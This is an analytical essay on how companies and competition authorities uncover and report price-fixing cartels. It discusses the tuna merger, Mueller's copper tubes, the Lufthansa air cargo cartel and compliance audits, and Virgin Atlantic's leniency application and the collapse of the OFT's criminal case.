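In mid-November 2015 Thai Union's chief executive, Thiraphong Chansiri, still expected a decision on 18 December. The Nation's *Thai Union scraps Bt54-bn deal* (2015) reported that he offered to sell Chicken of the Sea if the department let him buy Bumble Bee. The sale would have kept three separate companies in the market, a sensible remedy for the loss of a competitor but a much less useful one for any price fixing among the three.

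Two weeks later the companies abandoned the merger, as the Department of Justice announced in *Chicken of the Sea and Bumble Bee Abandon Tuna Merger* (2015). Bill Baer, the head of the department's Antitrust Division, said in the announcement that "the market is not functioning competitively today" and that the parties "knew or should have known" this from the start. The announcement did not mention a criminal investigation or any documents. Thai Union said that clearance was "now unlikely" in the time available and referred to a "higher level of complexity in the process", according to IndustryWeek's *Bumble Bee Tuna Takeover Gets Thrown Overboard* (2015).

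With hindsight, Baer seems to have been talking about the cartel. But his words also fit companies that followed each other's prices without an agreement, so they are weak evidence of how much the department had found by then.

### Leniency for one company, guilty pleas for the others

In May 2017 Bumble Bee pleaded guilty to fixing tuna prices from as early as the first quarter of 2011. Its fine was $25 million, according to SeafoodSource's *Thai Union blew the whistle on tuna price fixing*. StarKist also pleaded guilty, as did Stephen Hodge of StarKist and two former Bumble Bee executives, Walter Scott Cameron and Ken Worsham. In December 2019 a jury convicted Bumble Bee's former chief executive, Christopher Lischewski. By then Bumble Bee had filed for bankruptcy, and in *Tuna Tales The Antitrust Tsunami* (2020) Clifford Chance expected the company to have to liquidate its assets.

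On 11 September 2017 Thai Union told the Stock Exchange of Thailand that Chicken of the Sea had received conditional leniency. The company would escape prosecution as long as it cooperated, though customers could still sue it. Trade and legal journals reported that the company had blown the whistle. That overstates its role if the Justice Department had already found the cartel in the company's files.

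The Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, describes two types of corporate leniency. A company can get Type A only if the department has not yet begun an investigation and has heard nothing about the offence from anyone else. Type B remains available during an investigation if the company is the first to qualify and the department does not yet have evidence likely to convict it. Type A protects current employees who cooperate, which Type B does not guarantee.

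According to the journal article, Thai Union "may have received" Type B leniency. This would fit a cartel the department had found for itself. It would also mean the department did not yet have enough evidence to convict Chicken of the Sea, so the merger files had probably given it only a strong lead.

Much less is known about what the companies' own lawyers had found. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2017) concluded from the case that lawyers should review documents carefully before handing them over, which is where the merging parties apparently "ran into problems". If so, the lawyers who assembled the files had the evidence before the department did but missed its significance. Or they may have spotted it and warned Chicken of the Sea, which then hurried to the department before anyone there had read the documents. It is unclear when the company applied for leniency or which of its innocent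 managers, if any, learned of the cartel first, so its reporting delay could have been days or many months.

The people who wanted the merger may not have known about the cartel, which would explain why members of a cartel proposed a deal that would let the government read their files. Thai Union had its headquarters in Thailand and Chicken of the Sea was in San Diego, while Lion Capital was a financial investor. Managers such as Lischewski did know, but they could hardly have given the risk of someone reading their email as a reason to oppose the deal. The conspirators may also have underestimated how much they had written down.

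### Who reads what

A merger can expose a cartel at three points: when the buyer examines the target before signing, when the competition authority demands documents, and when the buyer takes control after closing. Different people read the files at each point.

Before the companies sign a deal, the seller's employees put contracts, accounts and other records in a "data room". The buyer's managers, bankers and lawyers read them to decide what the company is worth and to look for hidden liabilities, a process called due diligence. But a buyer, like the adhesives company's headquarters, is less likely to question good numbers than bad ones.

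A buyer that competes with the target also faces limits on what it may see. The two companies remain rivals until the deal closes, so swapping current prices and customer terms could itself break competition law. Their lawyers therefore put the most sensitive data in a "clean room", which only outside advisers and a few employees with no role in sales or pricing may enter. These people may not know the trade. In the adhesives example, the clean room would keep out a rival's sales manager, who might quickly notice that the target kept quoting 12 per cent too much to certain customers.

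A private equity buyer has the opposite problem. It can see more of the target's data because the two don't compete, but it may employ nobody who knows what a normal bid looks like. If the buyer belongs to the same cartel, as Chicken of the Sea did, some of its staff already know about the cartel and have strong reasons to keep quiet.

When the authority requests documents, its staff can read both companies' files side by side, including the prices that the companies must hide from each other. They can compare one sales manager's account of a meeting with another's, and they have no stake in closing the deal. The companies' outside lawyers normally see the documents first, but each firm sees only its own client's files and works to a tight deadline. The National Law Review advises merging competitors to check for improper contacts before they notify the authorities.

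American merger reviews may now expose fewer cartels. In July 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had returned to more targeted second requests, which the law firm Faegre Drinker expects to be shorter and cheaper for companies (*DOJ Returns to Targeted Second Request Investigations, Publishes Model Timing Agreement*). Collecting fewer documents saves time, but it also makes the department less likely to discover a cartel by accident.

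After closing, the buyer can read everything and question anyone, and its managers, like Christie's new owner, may have had no part in the cartel. But they now have to run the business, and the people who know most about it may be the conspirators. Other employees may be about to lose their jobs. In Financier Worldwide's *Minimising antitrust whistleblower risk in the M&A context* (2026), two lawyers warn that these employees may distrust their new managers and go straight to the government. Since July 2025 the Antitrust Division has offered whistleblowers a reward, normally 15 to 30 per cent of the criminal fine, if the fine is at least $1 million.

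### Mueller and the copper tubes

Mueller Industries, an American manufacturer, did report a cartel involving companies it had bought. It entered the European market for copper tubes in 1997 by buying two producers, Wednesbury in Britain and Desnoyers in France. On 9 January 2001 it told the European Commission about a cartel in copper plumbing tubes, and in March inspectors raided several of the other producers. Mueller received full immunity, and the European Commission (2004) announced fines totalling €222.3 million for the others. Mueller also reported a cartel in copper fittings, the parts that join the tubes, in January 2001, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* on that case.

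The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 3 September 2004* on plumbing tubes shows that Mueller was slow, although it looks like the model buyer. The Commission had occasional evidence that Wednesbury and Desnoyers had colluded before 1994, and it held Mueller responsible for taking part from 21 October 1997. The producers' representatives met, often in airport hotels, to share out sales volumes and agree discounts country by country. They called the senior executives' meetings "elephants" and the sales managers' meetings "sweepers". Mueller's representatives last attended a sweepers' meeting in Zurich on 10 December 1998.

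The company had not yet left the cartel. Two months later Wieland, a German producer, noted that Mueller would send nobody to further meetings but "promises otherwise to co-operate fully as before". Mueller stopped sharing sales statistics in December 1999 but kept some arrangements with competitors until January 2001.

The Commission's redacted account of Mueller's leniency application does not explain how or when Mueller's headquarters learned of the cartel. Due diligence is an unlikely source, because a buyer that had found the cartel in 1997 and meant to report it would probably not have let its new subsidiaries attend the meetings for another year. Headquarters may have learned of the cartel around the time of the withdrawal in December 1998, in which case Mueller took about 25 months to report it. But a company could withdraw for other reasons. Boliden's Belgian subsidiary resigned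 at the same Zurich meeting, apparently over a business dispute.

Another producer, the Finnish group Outokumpu, stayed away from some meetings in 1998 because it worried that they were illegal, but it did not confess. Notes by the Greek producer Halcor record that Outokumpu had taken this decision "at group level" but still intended to cooperate with the cartel. Outokumpu later returned to the meetings. It offered to help the Commission only on 9 April 2001, during a second inspection of its premises, and had to pay €36.14 million even after a 50 per cent reduction. If senior people outside the cartel made the 1998 decision, they had discovered the cartel more than two years before Mueller's report and might have obtained immunity just by asking for it.

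### What American policy offers a buyer

In October 2023 the Justice Department announced a "safe harbor" for companies that report crimes committed by businesses they acquire. The buyer has six months from closing to report the crime, whether it found it before or after closing, and a year to remedy the wrongdoing. The department can extend both deadlines if circumstances justify it. The acquisition must be genuine and at arm's length, the buyer must cooperate fully, and the report does not count if the crime is already public or a whistleblower has already told the department. A buyer that meets these conditions can expect the department not to prosecute it. The private equity firm White Deer Management was the first to benefit, in June 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses First DOJ Fraud Declination*, though its case did not concern a cartel.

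The Justice Department issued a single self-disclosure policy for corporate crimes in March 2026. It covers misconduct that a buyer finds in due diligence before or after an acquisition, but not antitrust offences, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. The Antitrust Division kept its own rules for those offences.

Those rules are much stricter. A buyer that wants the presumption against prosecution must report the target's cartel before the deal closes and meet all the requirements of the leniency policy. The parties must also agree to delay the merger, which may mean suspending the review until the department issues a conditional leniency letter or the marker lapses. The department can make them wait longer before closing. The six-month period does not apply.

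The law firm WilmerHale (2024) doubts that many buyers will use this provision. Before closing, the buyer bears no criminal liability for the target's cartel, so it gains little by applying for leniency. It can usually walk away, or insist that the target apply as a condition of the deal. If the buyer discovers the cartel only after closing, the ordinary leniency policy seems to apply, including the duty to report promptly. The department may then ask why due diligence did not uncover the cartel, and whether the evidence was in a clean room or among the documents the target produced for the merger review.

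A buyer that investigates thoroughly before closing may therefore find a problem that delays the deal for months. If it waits until it owns the company, it can still apply for leniency, though it will have to explain itself and may find that a whistleblower or another cartel member has already reported the cartel. A buyer keen to close may still prefer to wait, even though the department introduced the policy partly to encourage due diligence.

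The safe harbor would not have helped the tuna companies, because prosecutors must first establish that the buyer and the target were not in the same conspiracy. WilmerHale advises that a company that discovers such a conspiracy during a merger is probably safest reporting it without telling the other side. The merger partners would then be competing for a single grant of leniency. In the tuna case, Thai Union's subsidiary received leniency, and the company Thai Union had wanted to buy pleaded guilty.

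## Lufthansa, 2005: a compliance programme finds what other airlines missed

Unlike the tuna companies, the German airline Lufthansa reported a cartel that the European Commission knew nothing about. Its employees had told its compliance officers that the cargo business was fixing prices.

According to *The International Air Cargo Cartel* (Chen, 2023), more than 20 airlines took part in the cartel between late 1999 and February 2006. They sold cargo space to freight forwarders, which arrange transport for importers and exporters. The price combined a freight rate, which an airline's local sales office negotiated with each forwarder, with surcharges set by the airline's management for fuel and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for security. The cartel fixed only the surcharges, and the sales offices continued to compete over freight rates.

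Lufthansa published the fuel surcharge formula that the cartel relied on. In 1997 the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), drafted a scheme that tied the surcharge to an index of fuel prices. The US Department of Transportation refused to approve it in March 2000. IATA then abandoned the index and warned its members that using it to coordinate prices could be an illegal conspiracy. Lufthansa asked to publish the index itself, and when IATA refused, it put an identical one on its website under its own name. Under the 2002 version, the surcharge was to rise to 10 cents a kilo once the index had stayed above 135 for two weeks. The airlines didn't apply the formula automatically, and when the index came near a trigger, managers contacted their counterparts to discuss when to change the surcharge.

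A company lawyer who read IATA's warning in 2000 would have had good reason to ask about the new index. Lufthansa's lawyers seem to have learned of the cartel only four or five years later.

### From the compliance officers to the Commission

Bergman and Sokol's 2015 book chapter, *The Air Cargo Cartel*, bases its account of the discovery on interviews with Lufthansa's legal team. As Chen summarises it, Lufthansa introduced a competition law compliance programme in 2004. The in-house lawyers learned of price fixing in the cargo business after some employees told their compliance officers about it. An internal investigation found that the conduct was widespread in the company, and in December 2005 Lufthansa decided to seek leniency.

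It is unclear why the employees spoke up. A training session may have taught them that calls they thought of as routine were illegal, or they may have known this for years and only then had someone to tell. No airline flies everywhere, so airlines often carry each other's freight, and their managers have lawful reasons to talk regularly. Some of them seem to have given little thought to the point at which the talk turned to prices. Training can help such managers, but it would have done less for those at Amcor and Visy, whose use of a prepaid phone suggests they already knew they had something to hide.

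It is also unclear how long Lufthansa took to investigate and confess after the employees spoke, because they could have spoken at any time between early 2004 and late 2005. The delay was well over a year if they spoke soon after the programme began, but only weeks if they spoke in the autumn of 2005.

Lufthansa was also buying another member of the cartel at the time. According to the European Commission's 2017 decision on the cartel, it announced its takeover of Swiss International Air Lines in March 2005 and raised its stake to 49 per cent in July, after the American and European competition authorities had approved the deal. A merger review exposed the tuna cartel, but the Commission approved this merger between two cartel members without having any evidence against them. Chen's summary credits the employees with the discovery and doesn't mention the takeover. But Lufthansa would soon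 have to answer for Swiss's conduct as well as its own, which gave it another reason to examine the cargo business closely in 2005.

Lufthansa applied for immunity for itself and Swiss at a meeting with the Commission on 7 December 2005. The Commission raided other airlines on 14 and 15 February 2006. In the ten weeks between the application and the raids, Lufthansa's cargo managers could hardly stop taking rivals' calls without raising suspicion. Air France and British Airways later argued that Lufthansa's illegal contacts had continued after it applied. The Commission said it was aware of these contacts but saw no reason to withdraw immunity "given the particular circumstances". Lufthansa may have maintained the contacts deliberately to avoid alerting the other airlines, or some of its managers may not have known about the application.

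Immunity saved Lufthansa a fine of €338.3 million, the highest amount the Commission calculated for any airline. Eleven other carriers applied for leniency, all after the raids.

### More than 20 airlines and one early confession

Sokol (2014), in *Policing the Firm*, draws a much gloomier lesson from the same cartel. Sokol lists Lufthansa among the conspirators and blames "inadequate corporate governance on a massive scale" for the failure of in-house counsel and compliance officers to detect the collusion. Employees emailed and phoned their counterparts at other airlines to make sure everyone would follow the index, then told their superiors that all members would raise the surcharge, so some of the evidence was in the companies' own email. Sokol says the cartel lasted ten years, whereas Chen and the Commission date it from late 1999. Even six years is a long time for so many legal departments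 to miss it.

The two accounts share an author and are compatible, since Lufthansa's lawyers also missed the cartel for most of the time it ran. Twenty airlines colluded for six years, which makes 120 airline-years, or somewhat fewer because some airlines joined late. One airline confessed to the Commission before the raids, so a member had roughly a 1 per cent chance of confessing in any given year.

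Training alone probably doesn't explain why Lufthansa found the cartel when other airlines missed it. Keith Packer, the commercial general manager of British Airways' cargo business, attended competition law training in October 2004, the same year that Lufthansa's programme began, but carried on fixing prices. He later wrote, in an article that Chen quotes, that commercial executives see such training as a "tick the box" exercise and let their minds drift to other priorities.

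Lufthansa may have had better training, or compliance officers whom the cargo staff trusted. The more important difference may be what happened after somebody spoke. Sokol notes that detection could also mean having people in the firm who care enough to act and have the power to do so. An employee of another airline might have told the same story to a compliance officer, who then took it to a head of cargo who was in the cartel. This danger was real because senior managers at the head offices of a number of airlines took part in the contacts or regularly heard about them, according to the Commission's findings as summarised by the General Court in *Air Canada v European Commission* (2022).

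The Lufthansa case does not show that compliance programmes usually find cartels. The raids in February 2006 cut short any internal investigations at the other airlines, so an airline that was halfway through one now looks the same as an airline that never investigated. Lufthansa also had a better chance than most companies of hearing about its cartel because so many of its employees were involved, whereas only one manager in the adhesives company knew the whole story.

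This account comes from Lufthansa's lawyers, who had good reason to credit the compliance programme because it reflects well on them. The employees who came forward might give other reasons, such as worry about the Swiss takeover or a falling-out with a manager.

The Commission gives companies no credit for a compliance programme as such. Cargolux, LAN and Cathay Pacific asked for lower fines because of theirs, but the Commission replied that obeying the law is a "natural obligation". A programme therefore reduces a Commission fine only if it uncovers a cartel in time for a leniency application. According to the OECD, some national authorities, including those of Peru, Germany, Canada and Spain, can reward a company for a programme that existed before the offence, but only if the company reports what it finds.

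Sokol proposes giving companies more reason to search for cartels they belong to. The member that exposed a cartel would escape customers' damages claims as well as the authority's penalty, and all the other members would have to accept an outside monitor. Customers would then have to seek compensation from those other members.

### What a compliance audit can find

At Lufthansa, employees went to the compliance officers, but a company can also look for violations itself through a compliance audit. This is a planned check on whether staff are obeying the law, made without a specific suspicion. The OECD observes that authorities' audit requirements mostly concern the programme itself, such as whether training took place. At British Airways, a check of the training records would have shown that Packer was listed as attending.

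Auditors looking for a cartel must first choose which parts of the business to examine. Sensible places to start are markets with few competitors, similar products and frequent tenders. In air cargo, auditors who focused on the people negotiating prices with customers, as they naturally would, would have been looking in the wrong place, because the colluders were more senior. The sales offices had no say over surcharges and really were competing. The OECD suggests that audits also cover top managers' files and messages, although an auditor who reports to those managers may find that hard to arrange.

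Sales office pay was another clue, because airlines usually judged the offices on freight revenue and ignored surcharge revenue. Chen argues that this let the cartel raise the total price by fixing only the surcharge. A sales office that wanted to maximise the airline's profit would have offset an inflated surcharge by cutting its freight rate by the same amount. An office that got no credit for surcharges had less to lose when a high total price drove customers away, so it cut its rate by less. An auditor could have asked why the airlines competed so hard on freight rates and not at all on surcharges.

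The surcharge was supposed to cover the cost of fuel, but airlines generally charged the same amount per kilo from New York to Paris as from New York to Tokyo. The index also followed the spot price of fuel, although most airlines bought fuel on long-term contracts and hedged against price rises. Anyone in the finance department could have noticed this without reading any emails. It was a good reason to ask who had chosen the formula, though it wouldn't have proved a cartel.

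Auditors can also sample emails, chats and phone records. Software now does some of this work, for example by flagging suspicious keywords in messages to competitors. But at a cargo airline, a search for rivals' names would mostly turn up legitimate messages about shared freight. Comparing the dates of contacts with the dates of price changes would work better. By 5 September 2002, for example, the fuel index had been above 135 for two weeks, and the airlines discussed the timing before raising the surcharge in late September and early October. If a manager's calls to rivals clustered before every such change, an auditor should ask why. This method fails when the conspirators meet in person or use private phones.

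Expense claims may reveal those meetings. The adhesives manager's trips to a town without customers would stand out if someone compared her hotel bills with the customer list. The bills would show that she went there, but not whom she met or what they agreed. Auditors may also find signs of a cartel while looking for something else. In a speech on cartels and corruption, a US Department of Justice official warned companies that a suspected bribe to a foreign official found in an audit may turn out to be evidence of an international cartel.

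Auditors can use interviews to learn what the documents don't explain. They might ask a junior sales representative why his manager keeps raising the quotes he prepares. Questions can alert the conspirators, which is why the CMA wants firms with a real suspicion to ask few of them. A routine audit has an advantage here because auditors ask everyone the same questions, so nobody is singled out. Interviews can still fail, because guilty managers can lie and innocent ones may not know anything useful.

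Statistical screening searches prices and bids for patterns that are unusual under competition, such as prices that don't fall when costs do, or bids that repeatedly lose to the same rivals by a similar margin. It doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. According to the OECD, the European Commission recommends monitoring and auditing particularly to firms that bid for tenders, and American guidance includes questions about companies' use of screens. The adhesives company could search its own records for customers whom it always quoted about 12 per cent too much. But it would often lack its rivals' losing bids, which an authority could get from the customer.

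The air cargo case shows that a price screen may reveal little. The airlines' surcharges moved together, but they all had a public index to follow. According to research that Chen cites, surcharges stayed close to what Lufthansa's formula implied even after the raids. The researcher concluded that the airlines had moved from an explicit agreement to tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without communicating. A screen that compared surcharges during and after the cartel would therefore have found little difference, and it could not have detected the calls between managers that made the earlier conduct a cartel.

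Companies have had more success with screens for bribery. The brewer AB InBev built a tool called BrewRight to look for corruption risks when it bought its rival SABMiller in 2015, and now uses it on data from more than 50 markets. The OECD says the wider screening has been successful. But a bribe is a payment, so it usually leaves an entry in the company's books, whereas a cartel may leave no sign there except good profits. It is unclear how many cartels companies have discovered with their own screens.

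### Amnesties for employees

An employee who took part in a cartel can save auditors months of work by explaining what happened, but has good reasons to keep quiet. The company's lawyers represent the company, which can give an authority any information the employee shares with them. The company can also dismiss the employee.

Suppose the adhesives manager thinks there is a one in seven chance that her cartel will ever be exposed. She then has a one in seven chance of losing her job if she stays silent, but is certain to lose it if she confesses to a company that dismisses everyone who fixes prices. A strict disciplinary policy may discourage people from joining a cartel, but it also discourages existing members from confessing.

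Leniency can protect cooperating employees, as well as the company, from prosecution, but their employer can still dismiss them. Employees must also speak up before they know whether the company will apply for leniency or whether a rival has already done so.

A company can address employees' fear of dismissal by offering an amnesty of its own. ThyssenKrupp, a German steel and engineering group that had already paid large cartel fines, did so in 2013. Employees had about two months to disclose what they knew about antitrust and corruption offences, and the company promised not to dismiss those who did or sue them for damages. It could not promise them immunity from prosecution. It is unclear whether the amnesty exposed any cartel that the company didn't already know about.

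The deadline was a sensible part of the offer. Like leniency, an amnesty that will soon expire makes waiting risky, because a colleague may come forward and name those who stayed silent. A permanent amnesty would remove that pressure and might even encourage people to join a cartel, since they could confess whenever exposure looked likely. Even with a temporary amnesty, the company has to keep people who broke the law, which honest colleagues may resent, and employees may stay silent next time in the hope of another amnesty.

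Some employees do talk without a formal promise of amnesty. Chen's summary mentions none at Lufthansa, though managers may have reassured people privately. The junior representative in the adhesives company has done nothing wrong, so he doesn't need an amnesty, but he does need a way to report his suspicions without his manager finding out. The OECD recommends reporting channels that can bypass senior management, which would also have helped cargo staff whose bosses were in the cartel.

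## Virgin Atlantic, 2006: an investigation next door and a hurried internal review

Lufthansa's confession about the cargo cartel led to the raids of 14 and 15 February 2006. On 10 March, 24 days after the first raids, Virgin Atlantic approached the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the British competition authority before the CMA, about a different cartel, which concerned the fuel surcharge on passenger tickets. The only other member was British Airways, which had been raided over cargo.

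### Calls before the price changes

Both airlines introduced a passenger surcharge of £2.50 each way in May 2004, when oil prices were rising quickly. The Office of Fair Trading's *Airline passenger fuel surcharges for long-haul flights* (2012), the decision that closed the British case, treats this as a normal reaction to the market. But from August 2004, the airlines told each other about planned changes before announcing them. By September 2005 the surcharge was £30 each way. The OFT found that they had been in contact before every change except one in October 2004, when Virgin tried but failed to reach British Airways.

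Two pairs of managers made the calls. One pair handled press relations and had recently worked together on London's bid for the 2012 Olympics. The other pair were commercial managers who had known each other for several years. The calls removed most of the risk of raising a surcharge first, which was that the airline would lose customers and attract hostile headlines until its rival followed.

Virgin's commercial manager seems to have regarded the calls as a courtesy. Virgin cut its surcharge to £25 in November 2005 while he was in Japan, and on his return he left his counterpart at British Airways a voicemail apologising for not having warned him. On 6 January 2006 Virgin decided to go back to £30. The manager phoned British Airways at 1.30 that afternoon, more than two hours before Virgin told the press. When a colleague forwarded the announcement to the counterpart later that afternoon,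 he replied that Virgin had called him at lunchtime and added, "It's great news".

Several senior people at Virgin knew about the contacts. According to the Court of Appeal's *George & Ors, R v* (2010), the prosecution in the later criminal case named three: Paul Moore, William Boulter and the chief executive, Steve Ridgway. Ridgway admitted knowing about the discussions and not stopping them, according to Business Travel News Europe's *I did not take steps to stop them*. As at Amcor, the chief executive could have reported the cartel at any time, but it was discovered only when the company's lawyers heard about it.

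### What prompted Virgin's lawyers

In August 2007 Virgin said that it had informed the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) as soon as its lawyers learned the nature of the contacts, according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer. Virgin never gave a public date for that moment, as far as the record shows. The OFT's account of the leniency application begins with the approach on 10 March 2006 and gives no reason for it. The OFT's *Project Condor Board Review*, a 2010 inquiry into the failed criminal trial, also begins with the approach and says that Virgin's law firm, Herbert Smith, made it.

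The record therefore shows that the cargo raids came first, but not that they were the trigger. They are still the most likely explanation, because the authorities were investigating fuel surcharges, Virgin charged one, and the rival with which it had discussed that surcharge was under investigation. But an employee might have gone to the lawyers for an unrelated reason, or the lawyers might have found the calls during other work.

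If the raids were the trigger, Virgin discovered and reported the cartel within 24 days. But if the lawyers already knew about the cartel in January, the raids may only have ended their hesitation, and Virgin took longer to report it than it claimed.

Clare Montgomery, who defended one of the British Airways executives at the criminal trial, told the jury that Virgin had confessed because it feared the penalties it would face if American authorities found out, according to Breaking Travel News' *Virgin blew whistle on price-fixing to avoid millions in fines*. "It's a race," she said, and a company had to confess to protect itself even if it had done nothing wrong. It suited her client for the jury to believe that the conversations Virgin confessed to might have been legal. Her explanation is plausible, but it covers only why Virgin reported the calls once its lawyers knew of them, not how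 the lawyers found out.

Virgin's managers exchanged information with British Airways for 17 months and often made the calls themselves, but early press reports made Virgin look more innocent than it was. In June 2006 The Independent's *Virgin sparked BA price-fixing inquiry with tip-off to OFT* reported that a British Airways executive had tipped off a counterpart at Virgin, which had then informed the OFT. This gave the impression that Virgin had only received an improper call and complained about it.

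### How a raid exposes cartels in other markets

Companies that fix one price often fix others. The US Department of Justice's *British Airways Plc And Korean Air Lines Co. Ltd. Agree To Plead* (2007) announced charges against both airlines for fixing cargo and passenger prices. Sometimes the same managers are responsible for both products, or different managers have picked up the same habits, such as phoning a rival before a price change. Habits may matter more in this case, since press officers made many of the passenger calls and would have had little to do with cargo rates.

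A raid also gives lawyers a reason to look at records nobody would otherwise read. An airline that learns of raids on its competitors will ask its lawyers whether it has the same problem. The lawyers collect phone records and emails and interview the people who set the cargo surcharge. A natural next question is who sets the passenger surcharge, because the same fuel bill is supposed to justify both. Employees may also talk more freely when they know the lawyers are questioning their colleagues.

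A raid also makes it more likely that another cartel member will confess first. In February 2006 lawyers at British Airways had good reason to review the company's contacts with competitors. If they had found the calls to Virgin and reported them, British Airways would have taken the only immunity available. The cartel had only two members, so Virgin could not hope to share the blame with a third company.

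British Airways did not report the passenger cartel in spring 2006. It first offered the OFT its account on 26 July, six weeks after the OFT raided its headquarters on 13 June. Its lawyers may have searched only the cargo business, or they may have found the calls and failed to persuade management to confess. Even a prompt search might have come too late, since Virgin needed only 24 days.

The cargo raids had even less effect at Korean Air. According to the Department of Justice, its agreement with a rival on passenger fares between the United States and Korea lasted until July 2006, five months after the raids. A raid in a related market improves the chance that a company will find its other cartels, but two of the airlines with the most reason to look did not report theirs in time.

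### Amnesty Plus

British Airways had an extra incentive to confess, which put Virgin at greater risk. Lufthansa had already taken immunity for the cargo cartel, so British Airways could expect a large American fine. Under Amnesty Plus, confessing to the passenger surcharge cartel could have brought British Airways immunity for that cartel and reduced its cargo fine.

Virgin seems to have used the ordinary route to leniency. The Department of Justice announced that it had conditionally accepted Virgin into its leniency programme for reporting the passenger conspiracy, and did not mention a discount for another offence.

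In 2006 the Justice Department said that about half of its international cartel investigations had begun this way, with one investigation leading to another. That figure is now 20 years old, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens today, and it came from the agency that ran the policy and had reason to promote it. If it was even roughly right, though, companies already under investigation were one of the department's best sources of new cases.

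Some economists object that Amnesty Plus can also help to sustain cartels. Suppose that the adhesives company from the earlier example also fixes the price of sealants, and that each cartel would bring an American fine of $10 million. If the authorities catch it fixing the price of adhesives, it can report the sealants cartel and pay, say, $6 million for adhesives instead of $10 million. Taking part in the sealants cartel therefore lowers the fine the company can expect for the adhesives cartel, which makes the adhesives cartel more attractive to join. The company also has a reason to wait until it needs the discount before reporting the sealants cartel.

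The policy makes the sealants cartel riskier, though. Its other members know that the company may report them if it is caught fixing adhesive prices, so they may want to confess first. Whether Amnesty Plus prevents more collusion than it protects depends on the size of the discount and on how likely the authorities are to catch the first cartel. A company also has to know about its second cartel to report it, and Dargaud and Jacques's model suggests that managers may still hide the proof from a chief executive whose internal audits are weak.

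### The file that nobody checked

Virgin received a marker securing first place on the day it approached the OFT, but took more than four months to complete its account. It gave its first oral account on 20 April, a second on 7 June and its final one on 18 July. For the first three months it also had to investigate without alerting British Airways, because the OFT did not carry out its raid until 13 June.

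The OFT opened a civil investigation of the two companies and a criminal investigation, called Project Condor, of individuals. British law at the time made it a crime to dishonestly agree to fix prices. In August 2008 the OFT charged four current and former British Airways executives, who pleaded not guilty, making this the OFT's first contested criminal case. Virgin's employees had immunity, and Ridgway, Moore and Boulter were to testify for the prosecution.

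The prosecution relied heavily on Virgin. Phone records showed that the managers had spoken, but only Virgin's witnesses could tell the jury what was said. Those witnesses were as deeply implicated as the defendants and had avoided prosecution by cooperating. Both sides needed a complete set of Virgin's emails to test the witnesses' evidence.

According to the OFT's board review, the OFT first considered taking or copying Virgin's hard drives, but decided it would be cheaper and more efficient to let Virgin keep control of them. Herbert Smith instructed a firm of IT contractors, which built a database of documents that met the OFT's search criteria. The software could not read some of the documents and automatically put them into ten container files. The contractors listed these container files in an error report covering 454 files.

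Someone checked several of the container files, but not the one that held a key Virgin witness's emails. Nobody realised the containers held thousands of documents, and the people involved seem to have overestimated how hard and expensive it would be to recover them. Sorting the electronic evidence by date would have revealed the gap, but nobody did it. The OFT thought it unnecessary because its search already covered a fixed period. The OFT also did not ask Herbert Smith or the contractors to guarantee that the database was complete, because it assumed Virgin's duty to cooperate was enough.

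The trial began on 26 April 2010. The missing material, which included emails Moore had sent or received, came to light just before he was due to give evidence, according to the Centre for Aviation's *OFT withdraws criminal proceedings against current and former BA executives*. City AM's *BA execs walk free as cartel case collapses* reported that there were up to 70,000 documents. The OFT's first look suggested that almost all were irrelevant and that they did not fundamentally undermine its case, but neither the OFT nor the defence had time to read them properly. After the judge's rulings on Friday 7 May, the OFT concluded that it could not realistically ask for an adjournment. On Monday 10 May it offered no evidence, and the judge directed the jury to acquit all four defendants.

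Another email had already damaged the prosecution. CMS's *Collapse of OFT's case against one current and three former BA executives* (2010), a law firm's summary, says the email suggested that Virgin had raised its surcharge without consulting British Airways, and includes it in the newly discovered material. The board review describes what appears to be the same email but says that the OFT had properly disclosed it earlier. The OFT and its three barristers had overlooked its possible importance. If the review is right, complete disclosure would not have prevented every surprise for the prosecution.

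### Was Virgin too quick?

The board review does not attribute the collapse to haste in the race for immunity, in which a company calls first and investigates afterwards. Someone could have opened the container file at any time in the years between the search and the trial, and Virgin would have kept its place in the queue while the file was checked. A slower approach in March 2006 would have put Virgin's immunity at risk without making the database any more complete.

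Virgin's incentives once it had the marker are a better explanation. According to the board review, an immunity applicant generally has reason to do only what its duty to cooperate requires. It may want to disclose as little as possible, because customers can sue it and authorities abroad may also be investigating it. Herbert Smith resisted some of the OFT's requests by arguing that documents were legally privileged, commercially confidential or irrelevant, and it redacted other documents before handing them over. The OFT was slow to challenge this, partly because it feared deterring future applicants. Herbert Smith said that it had "properly complied with its obligations", according to the ABA Journal's *Airline, Law Firm on Hot Seat in Discovery Debacle*.

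Virgin may not have hidden the emails. Stephan (2011) points out that the gap could have been a single technician's mistake and that Virgin could have kept quiet when it found the documents. But he also notes that the outcome suited the airline well, because its executives no longer had to testify that they had acted dishonestly and it kept its immunity. In November 2011 the OFT announced that Virgin's conduct had not amounted to a failure to cooperate that would justify revoking its immunity (*Air passenger fuel surcharge*, 2011).

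The four defendants had spent 21 months under criminal charges when the trial collapsed, and Stephan puts the cost to taxpayers at about £1 million. In 2007 British Airways had admitted the infringement and agreed to a British penalty of £121.5 million, which the OFT reduced to £58.5 million in April 2012. Stephan quotes British Airways' parent company as arguing that the collapse left no grounds for the original fine. The OFT instead cited British Airways' submissions on the penalty and newer court rulings on how to calculate fines, so it is unclear how much the collapse contributed to the reduction.

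Virgin was still producing documents long after the trial. In August 2010 it told the OFT that it was answering an American subpoena, and the OFT asked for a search of that material. The results arrived in five batches between February and July 2011, about five years after Virgin's first approach. British Airways had admitted the infringement by then, and a civil case needed proof only on the balance of probabilities, so the OFT could reach a decision against both companies in 2012. The criminal case could not continue with such slow disclosure because a jury was already sitting.

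The board review recommended that the OFT itself control the collection of electronic evidence, or at least the contractors who collect it. The review did not claim that this would have secured convictions. The defence could still have argued that the two airlines would have matched each other's surcharges anyway, and the jury might not have believed witnesses who had been given immunity.

### Cathay Pacific and the Hong Kong route

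Virgin soon became the subject of a leniency application by Cathay Pacific, which had also belonged to the air cargo cartel. Cathay told the OFT about contacts with Virgin over passenger fares between London and Hong Kong. The OFT opened a case in 2007. It alleged that employees of the two airlines had exchanged commercially sensitive information between 2002 and 2006 to coordinate their pricing, according to *No Grounds for Action against Virgin Atlantic* (2012), a notice from Brick Court Chambers, the chambers of Virgin's barristers.

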